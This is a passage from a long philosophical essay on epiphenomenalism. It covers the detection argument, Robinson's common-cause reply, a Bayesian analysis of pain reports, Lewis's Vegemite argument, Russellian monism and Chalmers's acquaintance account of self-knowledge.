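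An epiphenomenalist would resist the fourth step. If psychophysical laws determine which physical states produce experience, then an omniscient being could use those laws to sort the world, even if our definitions are vague. Anthis would reply that we have not told this being what to look for, just as people had to settle what gold was before they could discover which lumps of ore were gold. The dispute is therefore about whether someone who attends to a burn has already picked out a definite kind of thing. Dualists think the feeling itself is enough to pick it out. Anthis shares this intuition but distrusts it because our ancestors never got feedback on such questions. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

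### The same account of what people say

Epiphenomenalists and illusionists would give the same explanation of why a patient with toothache says "it hurts". Nerves in the tooth fire, and the brain registers damage, forms a judgement about its own state and moves the lips. Both leave out the felt pain, illusionists because they think there is none and epiphenomenalists because they think it has no effects.

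The explanation has to cover the more philosophical things people say too, such as that no description could capture the redness of red. So epiphenomenalists also face the illusion problem, or something very close to it. They have to explain why a brain that experience never influences would produce such remarks.

Frankish uses this agreement to argue for illusionism, with an argument he takes from Chalmers, who sees its force but does not endorse it. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any actual UFOs, we have a reason to discount the belief. Many opponents of physicalism grant that we can likewise explain people's beliefs about their own experience without mentioning anything non-physical. Zombies would talk about consciousness with the same conviction as we do. Frankish concludes that our beliefs about phenomenal consciousness are no evidence that it exists.

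The usual answer is that experience is itself one of the things that need explaining, not a hypothesis for explaining what people say. Chalmers complained that anyone who thinks it enough to explain our judgements about consciousness "denies the evidence of our own experience". A blog post, *Baby You Can Drive My Car, Part 4* (2014), quotes this complaint and attributes it to Chalmers's "nonconscious physical brain". If epiphenomenalism is true, experience did not help cause him to write those words, and a zombie Chalmers would have written them too, falsely. They could still be true of the real Chalmers, but his writing them gives the rest of us no reason to think so.

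Rob Bensinger, who defends illusionism in online discussions, uses the same thought to get from epiphenomenalism to illusionism:

1. A brain can know about the exact redness of red only if that redness causes changes in the brain.
2. We know enough about physics to say that nothing outside physics causes those changes.
3. The exact redness of red does not reduce to anything physical.
4. Therefore, the exact redness of red is not real.

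Interactionists reject the second premise, and Bensinger thinks this puts them in conflict with physics. Epiphenomenalists accept the second and third premises, so the first premise implies that they could not know they are conscious. Bensinger admits that his conclusion sounds crazy, and says he holds it only because the alternatives are worse.

The first premise is a version of the detection argument, and an epiphenomenalist has to reject it. But the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. They imply that a brain could not know about the redness, and there might be things that brains cannot know about. Bensinger needs a further principle, perhaps that we should not believe in what we could never have detected. The forum post *epiphenomenalism leads to eliminativism about qualia* argues similarly but more cautiously. It concludes that, if epiphenomenalism is true,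 our belief in experience is unreliable, and adds only that it "may be more reasonable" to assume there is no experience.

Jackson came to accept something like the first two premises but rejected the third, concluding that experience is physical. Bensinger is so sure of the third premise that he instead denies that experience exists. Both positions are alternatives to epiphenomenalism, and the choice between them depends on how strange the redness of red seems.

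### Cryptic eliminativism

A theorist can say that consciousness exists but hold a theory that implies there is no phenomenal consciousness. This is informally called cryptic eliminativism. Critics accuse both epiphenomenalists and physicalists of it, under various names, but people do not claim the position for themselves.

The case against epiphenomenalism goes back to the philosopher Samuel Alexander. In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), he complained that the view puts something into nature that has no work to do. He compared consciousness, on this view, to a nobility that lives off the labour of its inferiors, is there only for show, and might as well be abolished.

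Jaegwon Kim summed up the complaint as "To be real is to have causal powers", which he called Alexander's dictum. He used it mainly against physicalists who think that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Thomasson (1998), in *A Nonreductivist Solution to Mental Causation*, describes him as arguing that such physicalists must credit mental properties with new causal powers that no physical thing could supply. Otherwise, on his argument, they have no justification for adding mental properties to the world.

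The dictum could mean that a thing without effects does not exist, or only that we have no reason to believe in it. Thomasson adopts the weaker reading when she says that without causal powers there would be "little reason to postulate" mental properties. Only the stronger reading implies that an experience without effects does not exist. Epiphenomenalists deny that reading, so anyone who argues against them from it begs the question.

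The stronger reading is not obviously true, either. *Strong Emergence and Alexander's Dictum* notes that the dictum "does not enjoy universal assent". A flash of light in the last instant of the universe, for example, would have no effects, but it would still happen. Epiphenomenal experiences are also part of the causal order, since the brain causes them.

The milder reading is harder to answer, and Irvine and Sprevak use a similar idea to argue for eliminativism. In their example, Lara wakes up after brain surgery and finds that things she remembers as looking blue now look yellow. Either her qualia have changed or only her memories of past colours have, and she cannot tell which by introspection. A perfect brain scan could show whether the surgeon altered her sensory pathways or her memory, but she would also need to know whether experience comes before or after memory in the brain's processing,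 which she has no independent way to find out. Irvine and Sprevak conclude that Lara does not know which qualia she has. If nobody can detect such differences, they argue, qualia contribute nothing to our theories, and we should remove them as "needless ontological cruft".

They also raise a good objection to their own argument. Lara's trouble comes from comparing today's experience with yesterday's, but someone who looks at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell the colours apart at once, without relying on memory. Interactionists and identity theorists can use this objection as it stands, but on the epiphenomenalist view the felt green and the felt grey do not cause the judgement that they differ. To use the objection, epiphenomenalists need to explain how people can know their experiences without being affected by them.

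Physicalists face the opposite complaint, that experience has effects in their theories only because they use the word to mean something else. Chalmers says that some type-A materialists deny that consciousness exists while others define it wholly by functions or behaviour, and he treats the difference as terminological. Tomasik quotes this with approval and draws a comparison with élan vital, the life force that some biologists once believed in. One person may say that élan vital is just the properties that define life, and another may say that it does not exist, even though they agree about every organism.

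Frankish, an illusionist, complains that physicalist explanations of felt quality "tend to take a covertly illusionist form". For example, some physicalists say that an experience has a felt quality when the brain perceives that experience through a kind of inner sense. Frankish grants that a creature with such a sense might judge that its experiences had an intrinsic quality, but this explains only the judgement, not the quality. He accepts that the complaint does not apply to type-B materialists, who are content to leave a gap between felt qualities and the brain. They have not changed what "hurt" means. Whether the complaint applies to the view that consciousness is an emergent feature like temperature depends on whether "consciousness" there means the feeling or the functions.

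We can clarify what a theorist means by "consciousness" by asking whether a zombie would have it. If the theorist means the brain's monitoring of its own states, a zombie would have it too, so the theorist is not talking about phenomenal consciousness. This test does not show who is right. A type-A materialist may answer that nothing is left over once we have explained the functions, so the zombie story makes no sense. When critics joked that Dennett should have called his book "Consciousness Explained Away", he answered similarly: "I'm just saying it isn't what you think it is."

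A zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that lacks consciousness. Epiphenomenalists and interactionists can easily say what it lacks, because they think consciousness is something more than the physical facts. Identity theorists think zombies are impossible, because a physical duplicate of someone in pain would be in pain too. But identity theorists who accept a gap in our knowledge still understand what a zombie is supposed to lack.

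The illusionist Frankish says that if zombies lack only phenomenal properties, then in that technical sense we are all zombies. But he rejects the usual picture of zombies as having no inner life. A zombie has the same introspective mechanisms as we do, and these make its experiences seem to it the way ours seem to us. So there is something it is like to be a zombie, in the only sense of the phrase that Frankish thinks applies to anyone.

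## Can a brain detect something that has no effect on it?

Epiphenomenalists disagree with illusionists about whether experience exists, but both sides explain everything a brain does without it. Critics of epiphenomenalism use this against the view. If experience never makes any difference to a brain, they argue, no brain could have noticed it. The detection argument has four steps:

1. An observer can observe something only if that thing affects the observer, so that the observer ends up in a different state depending on what the thing is like.
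2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience has no effect on anything physical.
3. Brains and measuring instruments are physical.
4. Therefore, if epiphenomenalism is true, no brain or instrument ever observes experience.

A thermometer illustrates premise 1. It measures the temperature of a room because warm air makes its liquid expand. A thermometer painted on the wall with its liquid at 20 degrees measures nothing, even when the room happens to be at 20 degrees.

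Epiphenomenalists have to accept premise 2, and premise 3 seems safe. But the conclusion is only about observation. To show that an epiphenomenalist's brain could not know about experience, critics must also claim that a brain can know about something only by observing it. Most of the dispute is about this claim.

### Balls and shadows

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a computer program that simulates balls bouncing off one another and shadows that follow the balls. Each ball determines where its shadow goes, but the shadows don't affect how the balls move.

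A programmer watching the screen can see the shadows because they change the pixels, which affect the programmer's eyes. But if some of the balls made up a brain inside the program, that brain could never find any sign of the shadows. It could work out the rules by which balls collide, but the shadows would never affect a collision. Epiphenomenalism may seem easy to imagine partly because we imagine it as the programmer would, looking at both the balls and the shadows from outside.

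Yudkowsky also considers a version in which shadows can affect one another and some of them form a second brain. This shadow brain could learn about the balls, since balls affect shadows, and it could correctly think "I am aware of my own awareness". But it could not make anyone say this aloud, because lips are made of balls, which shadows cannot affect. An epiphenomenalist can do without a second brain by saying that each experience is just the shadow of some neural activity. But then only the brain made of balls reasons and speaks, and no shadow has ever affected it.

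Yudkowsky allows that we can know about some things that no longer affect us. Suppose a spaceship travels so far away that nothing from it can ever reach us again. We can still know that it exists, because we saw it being built and have good evidence that matter does not vanish. We infer the ship from a cause we observed and a law we have tested. Epiphenomenalists can try to infer experience in the same way, from a brain state and a psychophysical law. Robinson replies to the detection argument in this way.

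### Robinson's reply

A deaf person who sees lightning strike a nearby tree knows that there was thunder. The electrical discharge caused both the flash and the thunder, and the thunder had no effect on what the person saw. Robinson argues that a brain state can similarly carry information about an experience that did not cause it, because the same earlier brain state caused both.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares two accounts of someone who says "I am in terrible pain". As before, M is the pain, and P1, P2 and P3 are successive brain states. P3 leads to the words.

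- **Epiphenomenalism:** P1 causes both M and P2, and P2 causes P3.
- **Interactionism:** P1 causes M, M causes P2, and P2 causes P3.

Robinson then argues as follows:

1. On the interactionist's account, M does not cause P3 directly, because P2 comes between them.
2. Nobody thinks that this stops P3 from conveying knowledge of M. So P3 can convey knowledge of M without M directly causing it.
3. P3 contains no record of how it came about. Someone who examined only P3 could not tell whether M had helped to produce it or whether M's cause had produced it without M's help.
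4. What seems to make P3 a case of knowledge is that it would not be occurring unless M had recently occurred.
5. This is true on both accounts, so epiphenomenalists have as much right as interactionists to say that P3 conveys knowledge of M.

Critics can point out that only the interactionist's account makes P3 an indirect effect of M. Robinson answers that indirect causation matters to knowledge only because it ensures that P3 would not occur without M, and that a common cause also ensures this.

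Whether the two accounts are equal at step 5 depends on why we imagine M to be missing. If M is missing because P1 never happened, P3 is missing too, whichever account is true. But suppose P1 happens and the psychophysical law linking it to M fails. On the interactionist's account, P2 then has no cause, and the person does not complain of pain. On the epiphenomenalist's account, P2 and P3 still follow, and the person complains of a pain that does not exist. So Robinson's reply works as long as the psychophysical law holds.

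Robinson also questions whether we should model self-knowledge on perception. If I judge that there is a penguin in the bathtub, my judgement is justified only if a penguin helped to cause it. *Knowing epiphenomena* (2006) develops the view that we know our own minds differently from external things. *Respecting Privacy* goes further and claims that nobody has ever observed an experience, even their own. On this view, we have experiences but observe the world outside. If this is right, epiphenomenalists can accept the detection argument's conclusion without harm to their position, because nobody observes experiences whichever theory of consciousness is true. But a physical brain produces the words "I am in pain", and we still need to know why those words should be true.

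Robinson often argues that epiphenomenalism is no worse off than its rivals, as he does here with interactionism. De Brigard, in *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014), tries to return the burden of proof to him. There is reason to ask for more than parity, since Robinson's comparison shows only that epiphenomenalists can know about their pains through P3 if interactionists can.

### Sand grains and a stopped clock

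Strøm-Hansen's *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (2021) defends Robinson against three objections by Dwayne Moore, but rejects one of Robinson's own arguments. Robinson had argued that if we could know a mental event only through its effect on a second mental event, we would have to know the second through a third, and so on without end. Strøm-Hansen replies that the series can stop, because a pain can cause a belief that one is in pain without anyone knowing about the belief. The causal account of self-knowledge is therefore coherent, but Robinson needs only to show that another account is possible, and the common cause provides one.

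Moore's first objection is that a common cause does not make one effect relevant to another. He imagines a twig that floats down a stream, hits a rock and knocks two grains of sand loose. The stream divides there, and one grain goes left and soon stops against the bank, while the other goes right and travels a kilometre before a log catches it. The collision set both grains moving, but the first grain hitting the bank has nothing to do with the second reaching the log. Moore thinks a pain is just as irrelevant to the report of it.

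Strøm-Hansen replies that the grains ended up where they did by chance, whereas epiphenomenalists believe that a law connects the brain state with the pain. On their view, the report occurs only if the brain state does, and the brain state always produces the pain. Moore considers adding such a connection to the story, so that the first grain sticks to the bank only if the second reaches the log. He insists that the grains are still irrelevant to each other. But someone who knew about this connection and saw the second grain reach the log would learn something about the first. Moore seems to assume that one event is relevant to another only if it helps to cause it, but Robinson denies this, so the objection assumes what it was meant to show.

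Moore's other example comes from Bertrand Russell. A man looks at a normally reliable clock, sees that it reads 5:40, and believes that it is 5:40. He is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly 24 hours ago. Moore says that our reports of pain are also right by luck, because the brain state behind them causes pain in our world but causes itching, tingling or jealousy in other possible worlds. Strøm-Hansen answers that the same reasoning would rule out knowledge of how the planets move, because there are possible worlds with different laws of gravity. The stopped clock is a bad guide to the time because it shows 5:40 whatever the time is in our world, whereas reports of pain do vary with pain if the psychophysical law holds in our world.

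Finally, Moore asks how anyone knows that the law holds. We can't discover it by introspection, because we can't introspect our neurons. If someone introspected while a scanner recorded their brain, Moore says, they would find only particular cases in which a brain state and an experience went together, and particular cases do not establish a law. This standard is too strict, since scientists establish every law from particular cases. Strøm-Hansen accepts that we cannot be certain of the law, but compares Moore's doubt with the worry that a demon is deceiving us about everything. We can trust our eyes without ruling out the demon, and we can likewise have fallible knowledge of our own experience.

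But a critic can ask whether any report or scan makes it even slightly more likely that the law holds, without demanding certainty.

### What a report is evidence for

Suppose a volunteer goes through 1,000 trials, and a particular brain state occurs in 100 of them. According to the psychophysical law, this state always produces pain and no other state does. The volunteer says "that hurts" 95% of the time when the state occurs and 1% of the time when it does not, perhaps by a slip of the tongue.

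The volunteer will therefore say "that hurts" about 95 times when the state is present and about 9 times when it is absent, or 104 times in all. If the law holds, the probability of pain given a report is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.095 / 0.104 ≈ 0.91.

Before the volunteer reports anything, we should put the probability of pain in any one trial at 10%. After a report of pain, we should put it at about 91%. Epiphenomenalists can accept these probabilities even though they hold that pain caused none of the reports, so Robinson is right that a common cause can make reports reliable.

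We assumed in the calculation that the law holds. To find out whether the reports support it, we have to compare the law with other hypotheses. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly it does so. The table compares three hypotheses that agree about everything physical.

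| Hypothesis | Probability of a report in a trial | Probability of pain, given a report |
|---|---|---|
| The brain state produces pain, and no other state does | 0.104 | 0.91 |
| No brain state produces pain | 0.104 | 0 |
| Every state except this one produces pain | 0.104 | 0.09 |

The probability of a report is the same in every row, because it depends only on how often the brain state occurs and what the volunteer's brain does next. The likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses is therefore 1, so a report is not evidence for one over another. The same is true of a million reports or a complete recording of every neuron.

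Suppose someone is 50% confident that the law in the first row holds, and thinks that if it doesn't, nobody feels pain. Hearing a report should raise their probability that the trial involved pain from 5% to about 46%. Reports are good evidence about which trials involve pain if any do, but they are not evidence that any do. However many reports this person hears, their confidence in the law should stay at 50%, so they can never become more than 50% confident that a given trial involved pain.

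The missing spaceship is different because physicists' observations support the law we rely on when we infer that the ship still exists. If matter often vanished, they would have seen it happen. But everyone's observations and records would be the same as they are now even if no psychophysical law held.

Interactionists are in a better position, at least against the simplest rival hypothesis, which is that nobody feels pain and nothing takes its place. Suppose that pain occurs and itself causes the volunteer's reports in 95% of painful trials. Under the rival hypothesis, the volunteer would say "that hurts" in only 1% of all trials, instead of 10.4%, so each report would favour the existence of pain by about ten to one. A sceptic could still propose something unfelt that has exactly the effects that interactionists attribute to pain. Reports would then be just as common as if pain were real,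 and the likelihood ratio would be 1 again.

All these calculations use only physical evidence. An epiphenomenalist may say that our own experience is evidence too, and Chalmers holds that we are directly acquainted with it, whether or not it causes our beliefs. Our experience would then be a reason to accept that some psychophysical law holds, but a different kind of reason from any that volunteers' reports or brain scans could provide.

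### Memories and brains in vats

The philosopher Michael Pauen raised a similar problem in 2006. Epiphenomenalists accept that there could be a world of zombies, with our physics but no psychophysical laws. Pauen asks what evidence they have that we do not live in such a world.

Pauen is willing to grant that each of us knows at any moment what experience we are having. But a law linking brain states to experiences covers many cases, so we need to remember earlier cases to have evidence for it. Memories leave physical traces in the brain. If epiphenomenalism is true, past experiences did not help form these traces, so the traces would be the same even if the experiences had been different or had never happened. A reader of Yudkowsky's made the same point by asking another reader how he knew that he had not been a zombie every day until yesterday. The second reader replied that remembering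 puts the brain into a state like the earlier one and so produces a similar experience. He also thought it simpler to suppose that the same law had held all along, though he later gave up epiphenomenalism.

Alexander Staudacher answered Pauen by drawing a comparison with the brain in a vat. Nobody can conclusively show that each of us isn't a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding it signals that perfectly imitate an ordinary life. But few people think that we therefore know nothing about tables and chairs, and physicists don't have to refute the possibility before they start work. Staudacher suggests that epiphenomenalists likewise don't have to rule out a world without psychophysical laws. He adds that interactionists face similar doubts, as the unfelt substitute for pain illustrates.

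The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to physicalists. Suppose a pain is identical to a brain state combined with a phase of the Moon, while memories depend on the brain state alone. People would then remember pains they never had, from days when the Moon was in the wrong phase, and no one could find this out. Physicalists do not seem to need evidence against this idea to hold their own view responsibly.

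Chan, in *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?*, doubts that the comparison with scepticism is fair. An unwelcome conclusion isn't enough reason to dismiss an argument, so we should find what is wrong with the brain-in-a-vat argument and see whether the argument about experience has the same fault. For example, we might reject the vat because it gives a different account of what causes our experiences, with computers and wires in place of tables and chairs. But worlds with and without experience can have exactly the same physical causes, so we can't reject the argument about experience for that reason. Chan is discussing Russellian monism, but the point applies to epiphenomenalism too.

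Another common answer to the vat hypothesis is that it is needlessly complicated. Appealing to simplicity also helps epiphenomenalists with part of Pauen's challenge. A law that began to hold this morning is more complicated than one that has always held, and pains that depend on the Moon are more complicated than pains that don't. But a world with the same physics and no psychophysical laws is simpler than the world epiphenomenalists believe in. If we have only physical evidence and choose between these two worlds by simplicity, we should choose the one without experience.

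Much therefore depends on whether Pauen grants that we know our present experiences. If I know that I am in pain now, at least one psychophysical connection holds, and it is reasonable to suppose that it held yesterday too. In that case, Staudacher's answer is a good one. But if epiphenomenalists can't explain how anyone knows their present experience, simplicity counts against their view.

### Lewis's Vegemite argument

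The philosopher David Lewis argued that the problem extends well beyond epiphenomenalism. His example was Vegemite, a yeast spread. No lessons in physics or physiology will teach someone who has never tasted it what it tastes like. A defender of qualia may conclude that people who taste it gain a special sort of information, which Lewis called phenomenal information. Stoljar explains in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* that facts of this sort would not supervene on the physical facts, and that, remote cases aside, nobody could know them without having the experience.

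Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, explains why a materialist cannot accept this. To do so would be to admit that two possibilities could be exactly alike in every respect that materialists recognise and still differ in some other way. He later developed the point into an argument in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), which runs roughly as follows:

1. Let V1 and V2 be two candidates for what Vegemite tastes like. Only one of them is the real taste.
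2. Tasting Vegemite produces a certain physical state, such as the brain activity that makes someone pull a face.
3. Perhaps the taste is V1, and a law connects V1 with that physical state. Or perhaps the taste is V2, and a different law connects V2 with the same state.
4. All the physical facts are the same in both cases.
5. Therefore, it makes no physical difference whether the taste is V1 or V2.

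This argument does not assume that experience has no effects. Under the law in step 3, the taste may cause the brain activity, even in violation of physics, so the argument applies to interactionists too. Lewis assumed that epiphenomenalism is false and concluded that there is no phenomenal information.

The argument probably does not make experience epiphenomenal in the strict sense. If arsenic kills a man, it causes his death even if cyanide would have killed him just as surely. Similarly, V1 may cause someone to pull a face even if V2 would have done the same under another law. But a detective who knows only that the man is dead cannot tell which poison killed him, and someone who knows only the physical effects of the taste cannot tell whether it is V1 or V2. Those effects are equally likely either way, so interactionists can find evidence that something causes the report, but not evidence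 of what that cause feels like.

Lewis avoided the problem with the reply that some materialists give about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. On this view, people who taste Vegemite gain only abilities, such as predicting whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He compared us to a device that stores information and also makes templates of the patterns it meets. A full description of a pattern does not give the device a template. When it meets the pattern, it makes a template and so gains an ability but no information.

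Stoljar sees a weakness in how Lewis treats the opposing view as dubious metaphysics. Many people who have never thought about metaphysics find it compelling that Mary learns something when she first sees red. It would be surprising if all of them had absorbed a philosophical theory without noticing.

Lewis's argument may also prove too much. In 1993 the philosopher Denis Robinson applied the same reasoning to quarks, which are among the basic particles of physics. Physicists describe quarks by their relations to other things. Suppose quarks also have an intrinsic nature, which could be either of two kinds, and different laws would produce the same relations in each case. Then the nature of quarks makes no difference to physics either. Anyone who accepts Lewis's argument has to deny that quarks have an intrinsic nature, accept that this nature is epiphenomenal, or find a relevant difference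 between quarks and tastes.

### Russellian monism

Denis Robinson's extension is a problem for Russellian monists in particular, because they think that the intrinsic nature of matter is experience or something that underlies it. They can reply that this nature plays a causal role. Chalmers argues that physical powers must belong to something, since a world of powers that nothing has would be empty. On this reply, the intrinsic nature of matter has those powers, so nothing would happen without it.

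Chan accepts that this distinguishes Russellian monism from epiphenomenalism, but thinks the detection problem remains. He imagines a world in which matter has all the powers it has here, but its intrinsic nature neither is experience nor gives rise to it. He calls such natures zombie bases. People in that world would say everything we say about experience. Their statements, like ours, would depend on matter having some intrinsic nature or other. But if our matter had zombie bases, Russellian monists would still believe their theory.

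Chan borrows a test from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who proposed that a belief tracks the truth only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Our beliefs about experience fail this test if zombie bases are possible. The test is strict, since our belief that we are not brains in vats also fails it. But the likelihood ratio gives the same result without the test, because whatever people write or say is equally probable whether or not matter's intrinsic nature involves experience.

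Russellian monists can answer that zombie bases are impossible. John Heil, for example, holds that things with identical powers must also have identical qualities. If so, no world has the same powers as ours without the same experiences, and reports like ours could not occur without experience. Chan replies that this necessary link is either a brute fact or something we can explain. If it is brute, we still have no account of how a brain could pick up information about the quality of experience, as opposed to the powers that go with it. If we can explain it, someone who understood the explanation could deduce the experience from the powers of matter. Russellian monists went beyond ordinary materialism because they thought nobody could do that.

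## Could an epiphenomenalist know that they are conscious?

If experience has no physical effects, no report or brain scan is evidence that anyone is conscious. But people with toothache don't need a report or scan to know that it hurts. They feel it, and an epiphenomenalist can say that feeling it is enough to know it. Critics answer that epiphenomenalism rules out this knowledge too. Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, because it concludes that if epiphenomenalism were true, nobody could know that it was, or even know their own experiences.

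The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the threat to self-knowledge the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism. Suppose an epiphenomenalist says "I am in terrible pain". By her own theory, the pain did not cause the words, so it seems that she could have said them without any pain. If so, her words are no evidence of pain, either to her doctor or to herself. Her theory also seems to leave her no reason to believe it, since a zombie, a physical duplicate of her without consciousness, would give the same arguments for it.

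### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

In *Zapping the zombies*, Robert Kirk quotes a 1931 passage in which the philosopher G. F. Stout imagined a world without experience. Human bodies there would still use bridges and telephones, write books, speak in Parliament and argue about materialism.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) imagines his own zombie twin, who spends hours at a computer writing chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness. The twin says he loves deep greens and purples, and he argues with zombie materialists, whose view is true in his world. He also laments that his own zombie twin worries about consciousness without having any.

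Everything the twin writes has a physical explanation. The same things happen in the real author's brain, so the same explanation accounts for the real book, and it never mentions experience. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It comes from four claims:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts settle what judgements people make about their own experience.
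3. The physical facts do not by themselves settle whether there is any experience.
4. We know that we are conscious.

The first two claims imply that every judgement about consciousness has a physical explanation. The third implies that this explanation would work just as well if nobody had any experience. So it is hard to see how people's judgements that they are conscious could be knowledge, as the fourth claim requires.

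Here, to judge that one is in pain is only to be in a state that leads one to say so and to reason accordingly. Zombies make judgements in this sense. A belief about pain may involve something more.

Chalmers finds it odd but tolerable that experience is irrelevant to explaining most behaviour. We can explain why someone reaches for a book by describing how their brain processes what they see. He finds it more troubling that experience would play no part in explaining what we say about experience. When we judge correctly that there are stars, the stars are usually part of the reason we think so. If epiphenomenalism is true, our judgement that we are conscious is an exception, although it seems more certain than the judgement about stars.

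Chalmers thinks that the paradox arises almost as strongly for type-B materialists and Russellian monists as for epiphenomenalists, and Chan names several philosophers who agree about Russellian monism.

It is not very surprising that a brain makes these judgements. Chalmers imagines an artificial agent that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. If someone asked how it knew that there was a red tricycle nearby, it would probably answer that it just saw the tricycle, not that sensors 78 to 84 were active, since it would not need access to such details. If it reflected further, it might begin to wonder why red looks the way it does. All this could happen whether or not the agent was conscious.

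### Acquaintance

The zombie twin also provides a direct argument against self-knowledge:

1. My zombie twin judges that she is in pain, and the same brain processes produce her judgement and mine.
2. Her judgement is not justified.
3. If the same processes produce two judgements, then either both are justified or neither is.
4. Therefore, my judgement that I am in pain is not justified.

An epiphenomenalist could try to reject premise 3 by appealing to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In our world, the brain processes that produce the belief "I am in pain" usually occur along with pain, while in the zombie world they never do. Robinson's reply to the detection argument also relies on such a link between brain processes and pain.

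Chalmers thinks that reliabilism makes our knowledge of experience too uncertain. We know about chairs through light, eyes and nerves, but a brain in a vat might have the same experiences with no chairs around. If we knew about our experiences only through a reliable link, we could suppose that this link had failed too, so that we had no experience although everything seemed the same. He says this is impossible, because experience is part of what it is for things to seem a certain way. He gives the same reason for rejecting a causal theory of this knowledge, on which we know our experiences only if they cause our beliefs about them.

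His own account has three steps:

1. Anyone who has an experience stands in a direct relation to it, which he calls acquaintance. This relation is not causal. It is not a belief either, since we have many experiences that we never form beliefs about.
2. Acquaintance provides evidence. If I believe that I am hearing a loud noise, my main justification is the experience of a loud noise.
3. A zombie has no experience and so lacks this evidence. Her judgement can therefore be unjustified and mine justified, although the same brain processes produced both.

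A critic may object that I would have formed the same judgement without the experience. Chalmers replies that without the experience I would have lacked evidence that I actually have. It doesn't matter that this evidence lies outside my brain, because the question is whether I am justified, and if dualism is true there is more to me than my brain.

Bayne disputes the point about certainty in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, arguing that Chalmers cannot show that acquaintance does better than reliabilism here. One difficulty is that experiences are distinct from beliefs about them, and Chalmers accepts that a distracted person may misjudge their own experience. So even if nobody can doubt a pain while having it, the belief that it is a burning pain, or worse than the last one, could still be wrong. An acquaintance theorist can accept less than certainty. *Renewed acquaintance*,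 for example, defends a more modest descendant of Bertrand Russell's theory of acquaintance.

Certainty matters to Chalmers because, he says, if our immediate evidence left open the possibility that we were zombies, we should conclude that we are, since this would give us a much simpler view of the world. His whole defence therefore depends on our acquaintance with experience. Illusionists, who think that experience only seems to exist, deny that we have any such acquaintance, and his argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

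### Beliefs that contain experiences

The other way to block the argument is to deny premise 1. My twin and I make the same judgement in the thin sense, but we may not have the same belief. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) develops this idea using Mary, the scientist who has never seen colours. When she first sees a tomato, she learns that red things cause an experience of a certain quality. She thinks of this quality directly, not just as "whatever red things cause in people". Chalmers calls her new concept a pure phenomenal concept.

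On this view, Mary's concept consists partly of the experience itself. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, compares this to asking for the name of a song by humming a few bars, which uses the song itself to pick out the song. Similarly, someone with a mosquito bite can think "I hate *this*", using the itch to think about the itch. A zombie has no itch to use, so she cannot have this belief, even if she says the same words. Because the itch is part of the belief, the belief can be about the itch without being caused by it.

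This works only if experiences can be parts of our thoughts, and Kirk argues that epiphenomenalists cannot explain how they could be. Neither my neighbour's itch nor a teacup is part of my thoughts. Kirk imagines that brain processes also produce tiny patterns of electrical activity, which match the processes in structure but, like epiphenomenal experiences, have no effect on the brain. Yetter-Chappell calls these patterns "Kirk's Currents". We could not notice, think about or remember them, and Kirk asks why an itch should be any different.

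### Dualism all the way down

Yetter-Chappell replies that Kirk combines a dualist view of experience with a materialist view of the person. If I am a brain, an itch that has no effect on my brain is cut off from me, as the currents are. But she thinks dualists should not accept that I am a brain. On her view, the subject who thinks and feels is made of experience, at least in part, and so are the subject's beliefs, desires and acts of noticing. When I notice an itch, the itch is part of the noticing, and the noticing is part of me, so nothing has to carry information from the itch to me.

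She argues that the currents are different because an electrical pattern, unlike an experience, can exist without someone who has it. We could define an object that consists of my mind and the currents, just as we could define one that consists of my mind and the Eiffel Tower, but neither object would be a person who was aware of all its parts.

It follows that a zombie has no beliefs at all, only the brain activity that would go with them in a conscious person. This is a large claim, but a natural one for someone who thinks that only an experiencing subject can have beliefs. The philosopher Anthony Rudd doubts that separate experiences could form a single mind if they did not affect one another. When someone watches a cardinal singing, the red, the shape and the song belong to one experience. Yetter-Chappell suggests that the psychophysical laws may apply to the brain as a whole and produce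 a unified experience from the start. She admits that this idea needs more work.

Her account also leaves the truth of some beliefs to chance. She distinguishes beliefs that are only about which experience one is having from beliefs with further content. If the brain state that now produces a feeling of cold had produced a feeling of heat instead, my thought when I attended to the feeling would have contained heat and attributed heat to me, so it would still have been true. But the belief that pleasure feels good has further content. If the laws had swapped pleasure and pain, my brain would have done the same things, and I would have had the false thought "pain is good" while in agony.

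Yetter-Chappell accepts this. She says we could have been wrong in this way but are not, because the badness of pain is present in our minds when we judge that it is bad. To explain why the laws are so convenient, she suggests that a benevolent God might have chosen them, that laws which lead to true beliefs might be more probable from the start, or that we may just be lucky.

However, the unlucky person would be as confident as we are. In her account, the badness of their pain would also be present in their mind, but their brain would not produce thoughts that attended to it. So someone can have a quality present in their mind and still describe it incorrectly. Her theory handles the belief that I feel *this* better than it handles beliefs that compare, evaluate or explain experiences, including the belief that epiphenomenalism is true.

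### What produces the report?

Acquaintance does not change the cause of the spoken or written report. The brain still produces it, with or without pain.

Chalmers grants that other people cannot be certain that he is conscious, and says we knew this all along. This is a fair reply if the complaint is only that reports do not prove anything to others. But the complaint can also be about the person who makes the report. Imagine a juror who reads conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, then tosses a coin to decide her vote. She has good evidence for her verdict, but did not reach it because of that evidence. According to epiphenomenalism, a person in pain likewise has excellent evidence that they are in pain, but the evidence had no influence on the judgement that makes them say so.

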